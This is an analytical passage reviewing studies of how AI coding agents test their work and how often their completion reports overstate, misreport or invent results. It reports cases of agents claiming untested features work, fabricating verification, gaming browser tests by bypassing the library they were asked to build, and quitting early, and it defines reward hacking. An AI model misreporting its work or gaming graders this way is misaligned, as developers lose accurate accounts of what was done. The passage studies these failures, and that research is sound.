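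Some faults also lie between links. A queue that delivers dates as text and a function that expects `Date` objects may each work as designed, but they don't work together. Suppose an agent proves that all six links work on their own, and each of the five connections between them has an independent 95% chance of working. The feature's chance of working is again 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, which illustrates Weyuker's point about combinations.

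Finally, an edit that repairs one part may break another. Gao describes a repair to the way Django sorts database records. The agent fixed the requested kind of sorting but deleted a line that another kind relied on. All six final checks on the repair passed. When Gao restored the line, the second kind worked again, but the original fault came back.

### Unsupported, false and dishonest claims

An unsupported claim is a statement in an agent's report that the agent's record of actions and results does not establish, whether or not the statement is true. People often use harsher words for such claims, but justifying those words requires different evidence.

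| Term | What makes it apply | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | The agent's record does not establish the statement | The transcript |
| False claim | The statement is wrong about the program or the work | The running program or the transcript |
| Invented test result | The agent reports a test or result that never occurred | The transcript |
| Lie | The speaker believes the statement is false and wants the listener to believe it | The speaker's beliefs and intentions |
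| Reward hacking | The agent scores well by exploiting how someone grades its work | The work and the grading method |

An agent's claim can be supported even if the agent did not directly observe what it reports. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a certain file. The agent had not looked for the file afterwards, but the researchers accepted the claim because the file had been missing before, the installation had succeeded, and the installation tool normally creates it. A stricter rule would require agents to confirm every routine side effect.

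Studies also use different standards for unsupported claims, so their rates measure different things. Yang and colleagues count a claim if its scope or certainty goes beyond the record, but a missing test is not enough on its own. *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the record contradicts it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard for "overclaiming", such as an agent saying it read a file it never opened. After a direct call, "Users can now export their data" would go beyond the record by Yang and colleagues' standard, but nothing in the record would contradict it.

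A true statement can be a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied under the traditional definition, which does not count a false statement passed on in good faith as a lie.

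A broken export button or a missing browser test therefore doesn't show that the agent lied. To call the report a lie, we would need evidence of what the agent believed and intended, and it is disputed whether language models have beliefs and intentions in the required sense. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by using a definition that requires no judgement about intent.

It is easier to show that an agent invented a test result than that it overstated a real one. If the agent writes "I clicked the button and the file downloaded" and the transcript contains no browser session, the statement about the click is false even if the button works. Inventing a result is also more serious than overstating one, because a developer who asks what the agent tested will get a wrong answer.

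Reward hacking means exploiting how work is graded, and it doesn't require a misleading report. Suppose a grader tests the export only with account 4127, and the agent makes the function return a prepared file for that account. That is reward hacking even if the agent openly describes the trick. An agent can also make an unsupported claim when there is no grader to exploit. Reward hacking and unsupported claims overlap if a grader reads the report and rewards confident wording, which may be one reason agents learn to make such claims.

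### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer asks whether the export works, and the agent answers, "All unit tests pass." The answer is true and the record supports it, but the developer will probably take it as a yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. He has been ill, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has tried to mislead John without lying. We can't assume that an agent intends to mislead, but its answer can still leave a false impression. Smyth and colleagues use the category "omission" for reports that leave a gap undisclosed without explicitly claiming that the work is complete. If the developer had asked only for the unit test results, the same answer would be fine.

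"It should work now" is harder to classify, because it expresses an expectation. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* does not count a success claim if the final message contains a hedge, but Yang and colleagues did count the OpenCode agent's "should start normally". Their approach seems better, since the reader can't tell from "should" what the agent tested. In the invented example, an agent might say "should" at 77.4% or at 99.5%. The developer can judge the risk if the agent writes, "It should work, but I tested only the export function and have not clicked the button."

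An agent may also correctly report that an untested feature works, but its claim is still unsupported. With the invented numbers, if 100 agents each tested only link 5 and reported success, about 77 of the reports would be true and 23 false. The developer could not tell them apart, because all 100 agents would have written the same sentence on the same evidence.

Lastly, an agent may say that it could not open a browser and so has not tested the button. If it did try and fail, this is an accurate report of incomplete work, which Smyth and colleagues call an "admission". But if the agent adds that users can now export their data, that claim is still unsupported. If the transcript shows no attempt to open a browser, the claim that it could not open one is also unsupported.

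An agent can do poor work and still report it honestly. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files and asked agents to review the files. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review. But users could tell from the admission that defects might remain.

### How models interpret the results of checks

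Two experiments by Gao tested whether models draw the right conclusion from the results of a check. The models received saved records of test runs and had to report the facts and give a verdict, but did not have to repair anything.

The first experiment used 25 checks from thirteen groups of tasks. It varied the scope of the judgement and the rule for making it, and tested every combination of the two. This gave four conditions, and running each of two models twice produced 400 responses. In one condition, the model Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses. It gave the right verdict in only 32 of those 40 and wrongly declined to give one in the other eight.

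So correct facts do not guarantee a correct conclusion. In these eight errors, however, the model concluded too little from its evidence, whereas an agent that takes a verification shortcut concludes too much.

The second experiment came closer to the export example. Gao gave two models 16 checks, with the test records either complete or missing and the description of the original problem either included or left out. Of the 128 outputs, 122 contained a verdict, and every verdict was correct, so a grader who looked only at the verdicts would have found no errors in them. But only 95 of those 122 outputs also stated the facts correctly and claimed no more than the evidence allowed. Sixteen misreported the facts, and the other 11 had the facts right but claimed too much.

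In a later comparison on four new tasks, Gao had models follow either an ordinary procedure or one that drew attention to the scope of the evidence. With each procedure, the models chose the right repair in six of eight attempts. The models also had to predict how three candidate repairs would do on three checks. They got the choice and all the predictions right in three of eight attempts with the ordinary procedure and in none with the second.

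Gao acknowledges several limits to this work. In the first experiment, the effect of the rules varied between models, and the second model, Qwen2.5, got so few facts right that its results are little evidence of how it interprets them. Both are older open models, much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. Repeated runs on the same task do not count as new tasks. Gao's separate repair study covers 118 attempts, but only 31 tasks and two model families, and Gao chose the tasks because they suited the question. Gao also came up with many of the explanations for individual faults after seeing the results.

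The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents misjudge a passing check in everyday work. It also does not show that Gao's detailed analysis finds more faults than running a project's full test suite. In two of the nine groups of repair attempts, ordinary tests caught all twelve failures.

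## How often agents' reports go beyond their evidence

Gao chose tasks that suited the question, so those experiments can't show how common overstated reports are in ordinary work. Logs of real sessions are more useful for that. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. In about 60% of them, developers worked with an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, they worked in a terminal, mostly with Claude Code.

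### Complaints about inaccurate reports

The study counts a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected during the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and wrote a record of every such problem, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded 46% of these records. In over a third of the discarded records, GPT-5.4 had faulted an agent for not doing something the agent might have done outside the log. Two human experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 records and judged 93% of the 200 genuine.

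GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into seven kinds of problem, and an episode could belong to more than one. Inaccurate self-reporting came third at 22.58%, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In over a quarter of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for instance when it failed to meet one of the developer's conditions but reported that it had.

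In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck "task 211" item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent said it had reviewed the documentation and code and run checks. It reported that all ten items were in place and that the "functional chain is complete". The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error, because the table had no column for extra addresses. The agent would have found the fault if it had tried adding one through the application.

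The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of completion reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, and some sessions contain several. The study did not count the total number of completion reports, so we can't calculate from it how often agents misreport their work.

Relying on complaints also misses some faults more often than others. A developer will probably click a new export button soon after the agent finishes, and will complain if nothing happens. If the exported file silently leaves out half of the user's messages, weeks may pass before anyone notices, and by then the session is over. Some developers also fix small faults themselves without telling the agent.

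From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of complaints per 100 developer messages fell by about 0.8 a month on average. A growing share of those complaints concerned inaccurate self-reporting, but that does not mean agents misreported more often. For example, if complaints fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share about misreports rose from 20% to 25%, complaints about misreports would still fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages.

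It is also unclear how much of the growth reflects a change in the agents. Self-reporting problems made up 26.66% of complaints in terminal sessions and 20.36% in editor sessions, and terminal sessions made up more of the data in later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

### What was wrong with 339 disputed claims

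Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the earlier study's self-reporting annotations and kept the cases in which a developer challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. This left 395 claims, which they checked against the session records. The records were inconclusive for 56 claims, and the researchers sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes.

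| Category | What was wrong | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | A required part was missing or still faulty | 110 | 32.4% |
| Overstated success | The program did not work under a promised condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| Overstated success | The agent treated an intermediate result as proof of function | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported observation | Wrong outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
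| Misreported observation | Wrong account of an action | 13 | 3.8% |
| Misreported observation | Wrong number | 11 | 3.2% |
| Misattributed evidence | Work or result credited to the wrong part | 13 | 3.8% |
| Misattributed evidence | Work or result credited to the wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
| Misattributed evidence | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 | 0.9% |
| Faulty explanation | Unproven cause stated as fact | 25 | 7.4% |
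| Faulty explanation | Incorrect technical rule | 17 | 5.0% |

A claim can have more than one label. Two of the researchers labeled the claims independently, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.757, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Of the claims developers caught, 235 (69.3%) overstated the agent's success. Only 13 misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what the action had changed. Agents do sometimes report work they never did, but more often they had made a real edit or run a real check and then claimed more than they had achieved. Signs of real work, such as a passing test in the transcript, are therefore present in many of these cases.

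The third subtype, with 16.5% of the claims, is the closest to a verification shortcut. The OpenCode plugin case belongs there because the agent tested the plugin's initialization with a mock client, then promised that it would start normally. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the 19-millisecond test, mentioned the mock client, and added that nobody had yet checked startup in OpenCode itself. The agent would then have received full credit for the test, and the user would have known what might still go wrong.

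In another example, a developer's server gave errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to the routine that creates the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before two other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When the agent reread the routine, it found that the routine split its database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine ran without creating any tables.

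### Untested user paths under other labels

The 16.5% excludes some disputed claims in which the agent had missed part of the user path. Two cases with different labels show why.

In one case, an agent raised a service's default search limit to 20,000, but the page still requested only 100 results. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure under a promised condition. If the agent had tested the service with its own request and left out the limit, the service would have used the new default and the test would have passed. To find the problem, the agent would have had to search from the page or inspect the request the page sends.

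In the other case, a developer wanted users to choose a domain from a dropdown list instead of typing it. The agent changed a form and its server code, ran a successful build, and reported "All changes are in place." But the page also had controls for adding and editing entries without opening the form, and these still had plain text boxes. The researchers label the agent's claim as incomplete work.

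The dropdown case also shows that a feature can have more than one user path. An end-to-end test that opened the form, picked a domain and saved the entry could have passed even though the agent's report was wrong. To avoid this, the agent has to find every place where users enter a domain before it decides what to test.

Checking the live system doesn't always help either. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result showed an older version of the code because the old program was still running and the new build had not started. The label for this claim is "wrong version", although the agent also had not established that users were getting the fix.

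### What it takes to sort out a disputed claim

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the report in 286 cases. The median case took three further messages from the developer, 19 tool calls and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer. In the slowest tenth, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes.

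These times cover the agent's responses and the commands it ran, including any waiting. They leave out the time between an agent's message and the developer's next one, when the developer may have been reading, testing or typing. The 12.7 minutes also include time the agent spent finishing or repairing its work, much of which would have been needed even if the original report had been accurate.

One of the longer exchanges involved a pull request from an outside contributor. The agent merged the latest changes, saw 225 tests pass, pushed the result and reported "Done". The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing under a different branch name, which didn't help, and eventually found that it had been pushing to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy. It then pushed to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request could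 be merged. An honest first report would have spared the developer the surprise, but someone would still have had to find the right repository.

Developers were also less happy in these exchanges. A language model labelled 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of a random set from other sessions, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Some dissatisfaction was inevitable because every selected case contained a complaint, but the figure was still 30.71% without the messages that first challenged a claim. The comparison doesn't show how much of the annoyance was at the report and how much was at software that still didn't work.

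### A sample of ordinary reports

Disputed claims show what kinds of mistakes agents make but not how often, because every case began with a complaint. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat and chose one report from each where they could. After they removed sessions without a usable report and messages that did not describe work, 435 reports remained.

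One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and another checked the labels. A claim counted as faithful only if the evidence supported its full scope, the conditions it covered and the version of the program it described. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. If an agent wrote "I added the export button" and had added it, the claim was faithful even if the agent had never clicked the button.

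Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Sampling error could shift the overall figure by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction.

That is a high rate for messages that many developers rely on when they accept work. But a report can contain many statements, and a single wrong one puts it among the 37.24%. A report that miscounts the changed files after a feature was implemented correctly is grouped with one that says a broken feature works. The researchers counted the unfaithful claims in each report but did not publish a breakdown by the eleven subtypes.

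The true rate could be higher or lower. When Yang and colleagues could not settle a claim from the record, they did not count it as unfaithful, though it may have been. They also took one report from each session, so a report from a long session with many reports was less likely to be chosen than the only report from a short session. They say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection.

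SWE-chat is not typical of all programming, because the developers in it chose to publish their logs, worked in public repositories and adopted agents early. According to Tang and colleagues, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses whose model is known, and the sessions date from January to April 2026. The 37.24% therefore mostly measures the Claude models those developers were using at the time.

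### Automatic detection

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims. The model receives a complete report and the relevant record of the session only up to that point, because a developer's later complaint could reveal that a claim was unfaithful. It picks out the statements that the record can confirm or refute, checks each one against the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The four categories in the table above guide what it looks for.

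For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, using their own labels as the correct answers.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
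| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful, or about one in five. FaithDetector flagged 421 of these and raised 42 false alarms. Asking the simple question identified only 289 and raised 78 false alarms.

Macro-F1 slightly overstates how well FaithDetector identifies unfaithful claims. It averages the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for unfaithful claims (88.91%) and faithful ones (97.21%). Faithful claims were almost four times as common and easier to label correctly. A developer who relied on FaithDetector would still miss about one in eight unfaithful claims.

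One false claim that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The agent had written a "Load more" button instead. The code was in the record, so the detector could compare it with the report without running anything. One false alarm was about a claim that installing a project's packages had created a certain file. The researchers had accepted this as a normal effect of the installation.

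The detector compares reports with records, so it can flag that "Users can now export their data" claims more than a direct call supports, but it can't show whether the button works. As in many tests of this kind, the same researchers developed both the categories and the labels, so the detector and the correct answers may contain the same mistakes. FaithDetector also differs from the simple question in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the categories.

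### Reports that admit a shortfall

Researchers working from session logs often can't reconstruct the program as it was when the agent wrote its report. *AgentSWE* partly avoids this problem because its tasks run in a controlled environment that keeps the files, commands and feedback the coding agent received. But the work is less ordinary. In the Creation tasks, a coding agent starts with an empty folder and builds another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the Optimization tasks, it tries to improve the score of an agent that already runs.

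Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote 61 final reports on these two kinds of task. Forty described the work as complete, and the other 21 described it as partly unfinished or failed. The benchmark's researchers found that the records contradicted nine of the 40 reports of complete work, six on Creation tasks and three on Optimization tasks, and none of the other 21.

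If admitting a shortfall had nothing to do with accuracy, the chance of all nine contradicted reports falling among the 40 would be about 1.6%. This calculation treats the reports as independent, which they aren't, since the same five models wrote all of them. Also, only 21 reports admitted a shortfall. Even if the record contradicted 5% of such reports in the long run, a group that small would contain no contradicted report about a third of the time. The pattern is partly to be expected, because an agent that writes "the program fails on one of the two examples" has claimed less that a record could contradict. Still, the result gives developers some reason to be more suspicious of a plain "complete" than of a report that lists what is missing.

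In four of the six contradicted Creation reports, the model said that code, or a path through the code, worked when it had never run it in its final form. One of these was GPT-5.6 Sol's report on a repair program whose last version it had not tested. The other two reports conflicted with feedback the model had already received. For example, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated and said that all its citations led to a source, but one round earlier the judge had scored both test reports 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

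The Optimization reports contained different errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its notes showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which its final version had done worse. In another run, GPT-5.5 described improvements that were not in the program it delivered. They came from a later version that the benchmark had not selected.

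Nine out of 61 is about 15%, well below the 37.24% in the sample of ordinary reports, but the standard is stricter because a report counts only if the record contradicts it. An agent with little evidence that its program works can still report that it does without being counted. The test results suggest that this happened often. Only three of the 50 Creation programs scored above 50 out of 100 on cases the model had not seen. Seventeen Creation reports claimed completion without contradicting the record, so at least 14 of them were about programs that scored 50 or less.

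Agents that coding agents had modified also made unsupported claims. In a third group of tasks, *AgentSWE* had models add features to existing agents, then ran the modified agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced something to test, the modified agent reported an outcome that its own logs or files contradicted. One said that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, when it had not applied the change locally at all. A developer who has a coding agent build another agent may therefore have to check both the coding agent's report on its work and the new agent's own reports.

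### Figures from Anthropic's system cards

A system card describes an AI company's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, measures false reports during training, when the model attempts many practice tasks and is rewarded for doing well. An automatic classifier checked these attempts and flagged those in which the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done.

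On tasks given to several models, the classifier flagged 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.46% by Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison. The rate for newer models was between 0.16% and 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%. The card calls this behaviour "lying about its own work", but the classifier checks for a contradiction and doesn't establish what the model believed. In separate automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

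Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the 0.18% rate covers plain contradictions but not reports that merely go beyond their evidence. If the model called the export function directly and then reported that the button worked, the classifier would probably not flag it. Practice tasks also differ from a developer's project, and many may end without anything like a report to a user.

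The rate depends heavily on the situation. Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's website, gives figures from an earlier Anthropic card for a much harder test of honesty, in which the model had to summarise a coding session where tests were failing and some features did not exist yet. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6's rate on this test is about 140 times its rate in the training data, presumably because most training attempts had fewer problems to report.

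Both measurements suggest that newer Claude models misreport their work less often. This fits the logs, in which complaints of all kinds became rarer, although self-reporting problems made up a larger share of them. The 37.24% from early 2026 may therefore be too high for current models, but none of these studies repeated that sampling on more recent sessions. Fable 5.1 already has a successor. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the testing organisation METR as calling the new model a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable results. Better results on such tasks should leave an agent with fewer failures to misreport, but they do not show that it reports the remaining failures accurately.

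### Why the rates can't be combined

The rates range from 0.18% to 69.3%, largely because each study counted something different.

| Source | Rate | Counted out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | The objection concerned an inaccurate report |
| Yang and colleagues, disputed claims | 69.3% | 339 claims that a developer challenged and the agent took back | The claim overstated success |
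| Yang and colleagues, sampled reports | 37.24% | 435 reports, one per session | At least one claim conflicted with the record or went beyond it |
| *AgentSWE* | 15% | 61 final reports | The record contradicted the report |
| Anthropic | 0.18% | Training attempts by Mythos 5.1 | The final account clearly contradicted the work |

The two studies of session logs also overlap. The 339 disputed claims come from annotations in the larger study, so they show what some of those complaints were about but aren't independent evidence that such complaints are common. The 435 reports are a separate sample, but they also come from SWE-chat.

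These figures don't give a reliable estimate of how many reports contain a verification shortcut. Multiplying the share of reports with an unfaithful claim (37.24%) by the share of disputed claims that treat an intermediate result as proof (16.5%) gives about 6%. But the 16.5% comes from claims that developers noticed and agents admitted, which may be quite different from the unfaithful claims in an ordinary report. It also leaves out cases such as the search limit and the dropdown list.

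None of these studies measures how often agents skip part of the user path. Suppose an agent calls the export function directly, gets a correct file and reports that users can now export their data. If the export button works, the developer has no reason to object, so the report won't appear among the complaints or the disputed claims. *AgentSWE*'s standard and Anthropic's classifier would probably pass it too, because nothing in the record contradicts it. Of the counts in the table, only the one from the sample of 435 reports could include it, and that count doesn't separate such reports from those that give the wrong number of files.

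An agent might also make the same direct call and write, "I tested the export function but not the button." This agent has skipped just as much of the user path, but its report is accurate, so none of the five counts would include it.

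## Why agents choose the narrower test

Several things could lead an agent to call the export function but never try the button. Testing the whole path takes more time and equipment. Training and benchmarks mostly reward agents for passing tests, and agents may treat the tests they can see as the goal. Developers often don't specify what counts as "done". All of these explanations could be true at once, and few experiments separate them. The most informative experiment gave agents the same job with and without a set of browser tests.

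### A data table rebuilt 18 times

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, a set of interface components that Microsoft uses in Office and Teams. Users of the table can select rows, sort and resize columns, and move between cells with the keyboard. The original uses React, a framework for building web pages, and the agents had to use another framework, Angular. They had the original's source code, so they could look up how any feature should behave. Their instructions asked for a reusable library of separate components.

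Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a terminal harness. One used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers scored the results with 222 Playwright tests, each of which checks something a user could observe, such as whether the sort arrow moves to a column after a click. A library has no page of its own, so the tests run against a demo application that is supposed to use the library.

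Each agent did the job three times under each of three conditions:

- **No browser tests.** The instructions told the agent to build and test its components, verify that they behaved like the original, and stop when it believed the work was complete and correct.
- **Browser tests with a warning.** The agent could run the 222 tests at any time and see which ones passed, but could not read their code. The instructions told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
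- **Browser tests without the warning.** The agent had the same tests. The instructions told it to verify its work with them and to finish when they passed and it had covered what the task required.

A high score shows that the demo works, but an agent can get one by writing the sorting code directly into the demo instead of the library. Ma and colleagues therefore inspected four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they recorded whether the demo used the library's version, ignored it, or had no working one to use.

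The researchers then disabled library code to check these verdicts. In one Claude run, they made the method that sets a column's width do nothing, and 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. The same change to a GPT-5.5 library left all 29 passing, because the demo had its own copy of the resizing code. They repeated this for all 12 library parts they had classed as unused, and the number of passing tests never changed.

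| Condition | Model | Scores out of 222 | Library parts unused or missing in each run, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No browser tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No browser tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
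| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

### Falling back on unit tests

Without the browser tests, the agents built real libraries but left out 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work with unit tests they wrote themselves, and none ran Playwright.

In five of the six runs, the agents did not discuss browser testing in their readable reasoning. In the sixth, Claude had a server running and had seen that the page's HTML was correct. It considered a fuller test in a headless browser (one without a visible window) but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". This run scored 189, the highest of the six.

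Claude's reason is similar to assuming that the export function is the whole export feature. Claude's unit tests may well have covered the logic, but a user who clicks a column heading also needs the click to run that logic and the page to show the result.

Nothing in the setup prevented a browser test. The agents had unrestricted internet access and could install any software without asking. No run hit a time or token limit, and Claude stopped after 17 to 27 minutes. An agent would still have had to install a browser, build a page that used the library and write the tests, and that effort may have deterred it.

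The choice of unit tests is probably not the only reason for the lower scores. When Claude had the browser tests, it worked for 65 to 221 minutes, and it could see from the names of the failing tests which behaviours it still had to build. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the extra work and information from the benefit of testing in a browser.

### High scores from unused libraries

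Eleven of the 12 runs with browser tests available scored 221 or 222. Claude ran the tests 35 to 114 times per run, so it readily tested in a browser once someone else had written the tests.

In seven of the 12 runs, at least one part of the library was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Its completion report listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and included a statement that all the tests had passed. In another run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

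These reports were wrong even though the tests used a real browser. The library's direct users are programmers, and none of the 222 tests checked whether a programmer could add the table to another application. For this project, testing the demo in a browser could itself become a verification shortcut.

Claude also dropped other work that the tests didn't score. Without the browser tests, all three of its libraries included the file needed to publish them as a package, and each had 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of its six runs with the browser tests produced the package file or any unit test files.

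The one low score among the 12 came from a GPT-5.5 run in which the agent looked at the test command's help page but never ran the tests. The agent finished in about nine minutes and delivered a working library that scored 161. Having the tests available did not lead this agent to write code to pass them, though this is only one run.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked "validation self-awareness", by which they mean choosing a check that suits the product and running it without being asked. The term describes the behaviour without explaining it, and they leave open whether the lack comes from training or something else.

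### Limits of the experiment

Eighteen runs on one task, with one harness and two models, can't show how common this behaviour is. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

The comparisons within the experiment are uncertain too. With the tests available, GPT-5.5 left library parts unused or missing in five of its six runs, and Claude did so in two of six. The problem occurred in two of the six runs with the warning and five of the six without it. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 24% of the time in either comparison, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.5 is more prone to the problem than Claude or that the warning helps.

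The conditions also differed in what the agents had to build. Agents with the browser tests had to build a demo to run them on, and they could put code there instead of in the library. Agents without the tests delivered only a library, so they could hardly have bypassed it.

To score those libraries, the researchers had to write six demos themselves. One demo initially supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and correcting the demo lowered the score from 170 to 148. Ma and colleagues estimate that the remaining errors affect one to eight behaviours per run, too few to close the gap to 222.

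The claim that the agents in five runs never considered browser testing is based on summaries of their reasoning. The model providers encrypt the full reasoning, so an agent may have considered a browser test that the summary left out.

### The cost of a wider test

The most obvious reason agents choose narrow tests is that they take less work. A direct call may take one terminal command, but testing the button takes a running server, a database, a queue, a worker, a browser and a test account that can log in. If the login sends a code to a phone, the agent may not be able to get past the first page.

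*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which describes a system for generating and testing web applications, lists similar difficulties. Someone has to deploy the application, operate it in a browser, and derive tests from vague requirements. The paper also calls ready-made agents that operate a screen "often imprecise, expensive".

Agents can have trouble running even narrow tests. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,200 runs on bug-fixing tasks. In one run, Claude Code ran the same Django test eight times without changing its fix and kept getting the same error about a module. Agents repeated an identical test on unchanged code in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the harness and model. One common cause was that the agents didn't know how the project ran its tests.

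A browser test has more parts to set up, so setup problems could easily lead an agent to avoid one. But an agent that runs the same failing command eight times doesn't seem to be trying to save money. The repeated tests accounted for up to 5.39% of a task's cost.

A harness can also steer an agent towards quick checks. Claude Code's built-in instructions include "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." Claude Code kept rewriting near-identical scripts, mostly as throwaway commands, while a simpler harness without the instruction also saved many to files. Hu and colleagues think the instruction explains the difference. A throwaway command suits a direct call, but a browser test usually needs a file, so the instruction might discourage browser tests. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

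One experiment suggests that setup cost can't be the whole explanation. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, six models built the same small program for managing tasks. It kept all its data in memory and needed no database or browser, so running the finished demo took a single command. Even so, the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 in running the demo was part of a much wider spread:

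| Model | Trials in which the agent ran the demo |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped after about 12 turns on average, although it could have taken 50. Haiku ran the demo more often than GPT-5, although its programs scored lower for quality (an average of 6.55 out of 10 against 7.08). This fits poorly with the paper's view that running the demo is a sign of a capable model. The two Anthropic models are at the top of the table and the two Google models are at the bottom. This might reflect differences in training, but with only two models from each company, that is a guess.

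*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) had coding agents write tests with mocks under different time limits. With more time, far more of the tests ran, but the mocks' faithfulness to the real components did not improve as much. A tight deadline can therefore better explain a test that doesn't run than a mock queue that accepts jobs the real queue would reject.

### Stopping early and writing poor tests

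Agents also stop testing before they have to. In *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) asked Google's Gemini CLI to write tests for a Java class and maximise their code coverage. The agent reported that it had "generated and verified" the tests. When the researchers asked about coverage, it answered that the tests ran about 42% of the lines and 31% of the branches (the possible outcomes of each decision in the code), and that the class needed further testing. The agent could evidently measure the shortfall, but it hadn't mentioned it in its first report.

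Gu and colleagues then built a supervising program that measures coverage after each round and decides whether to send the agent back to work. With the supervisor, line coverage was 32.3% higher for Gemini CLI and 6.0% higher for Claude Code. Some of the gain may come from a code analysis tool that the supervisor could offer the agent. Still, both agents had stopped before reaching the coverage they could achieve. Anthropic has also observed agents stopping work early and judging their own work too leniently.

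An agent that stops writing unit tests at 31% branch coverage, when explicitly told to maximise coverage, may be even less likely to start a browser test that nobody has mentioned.

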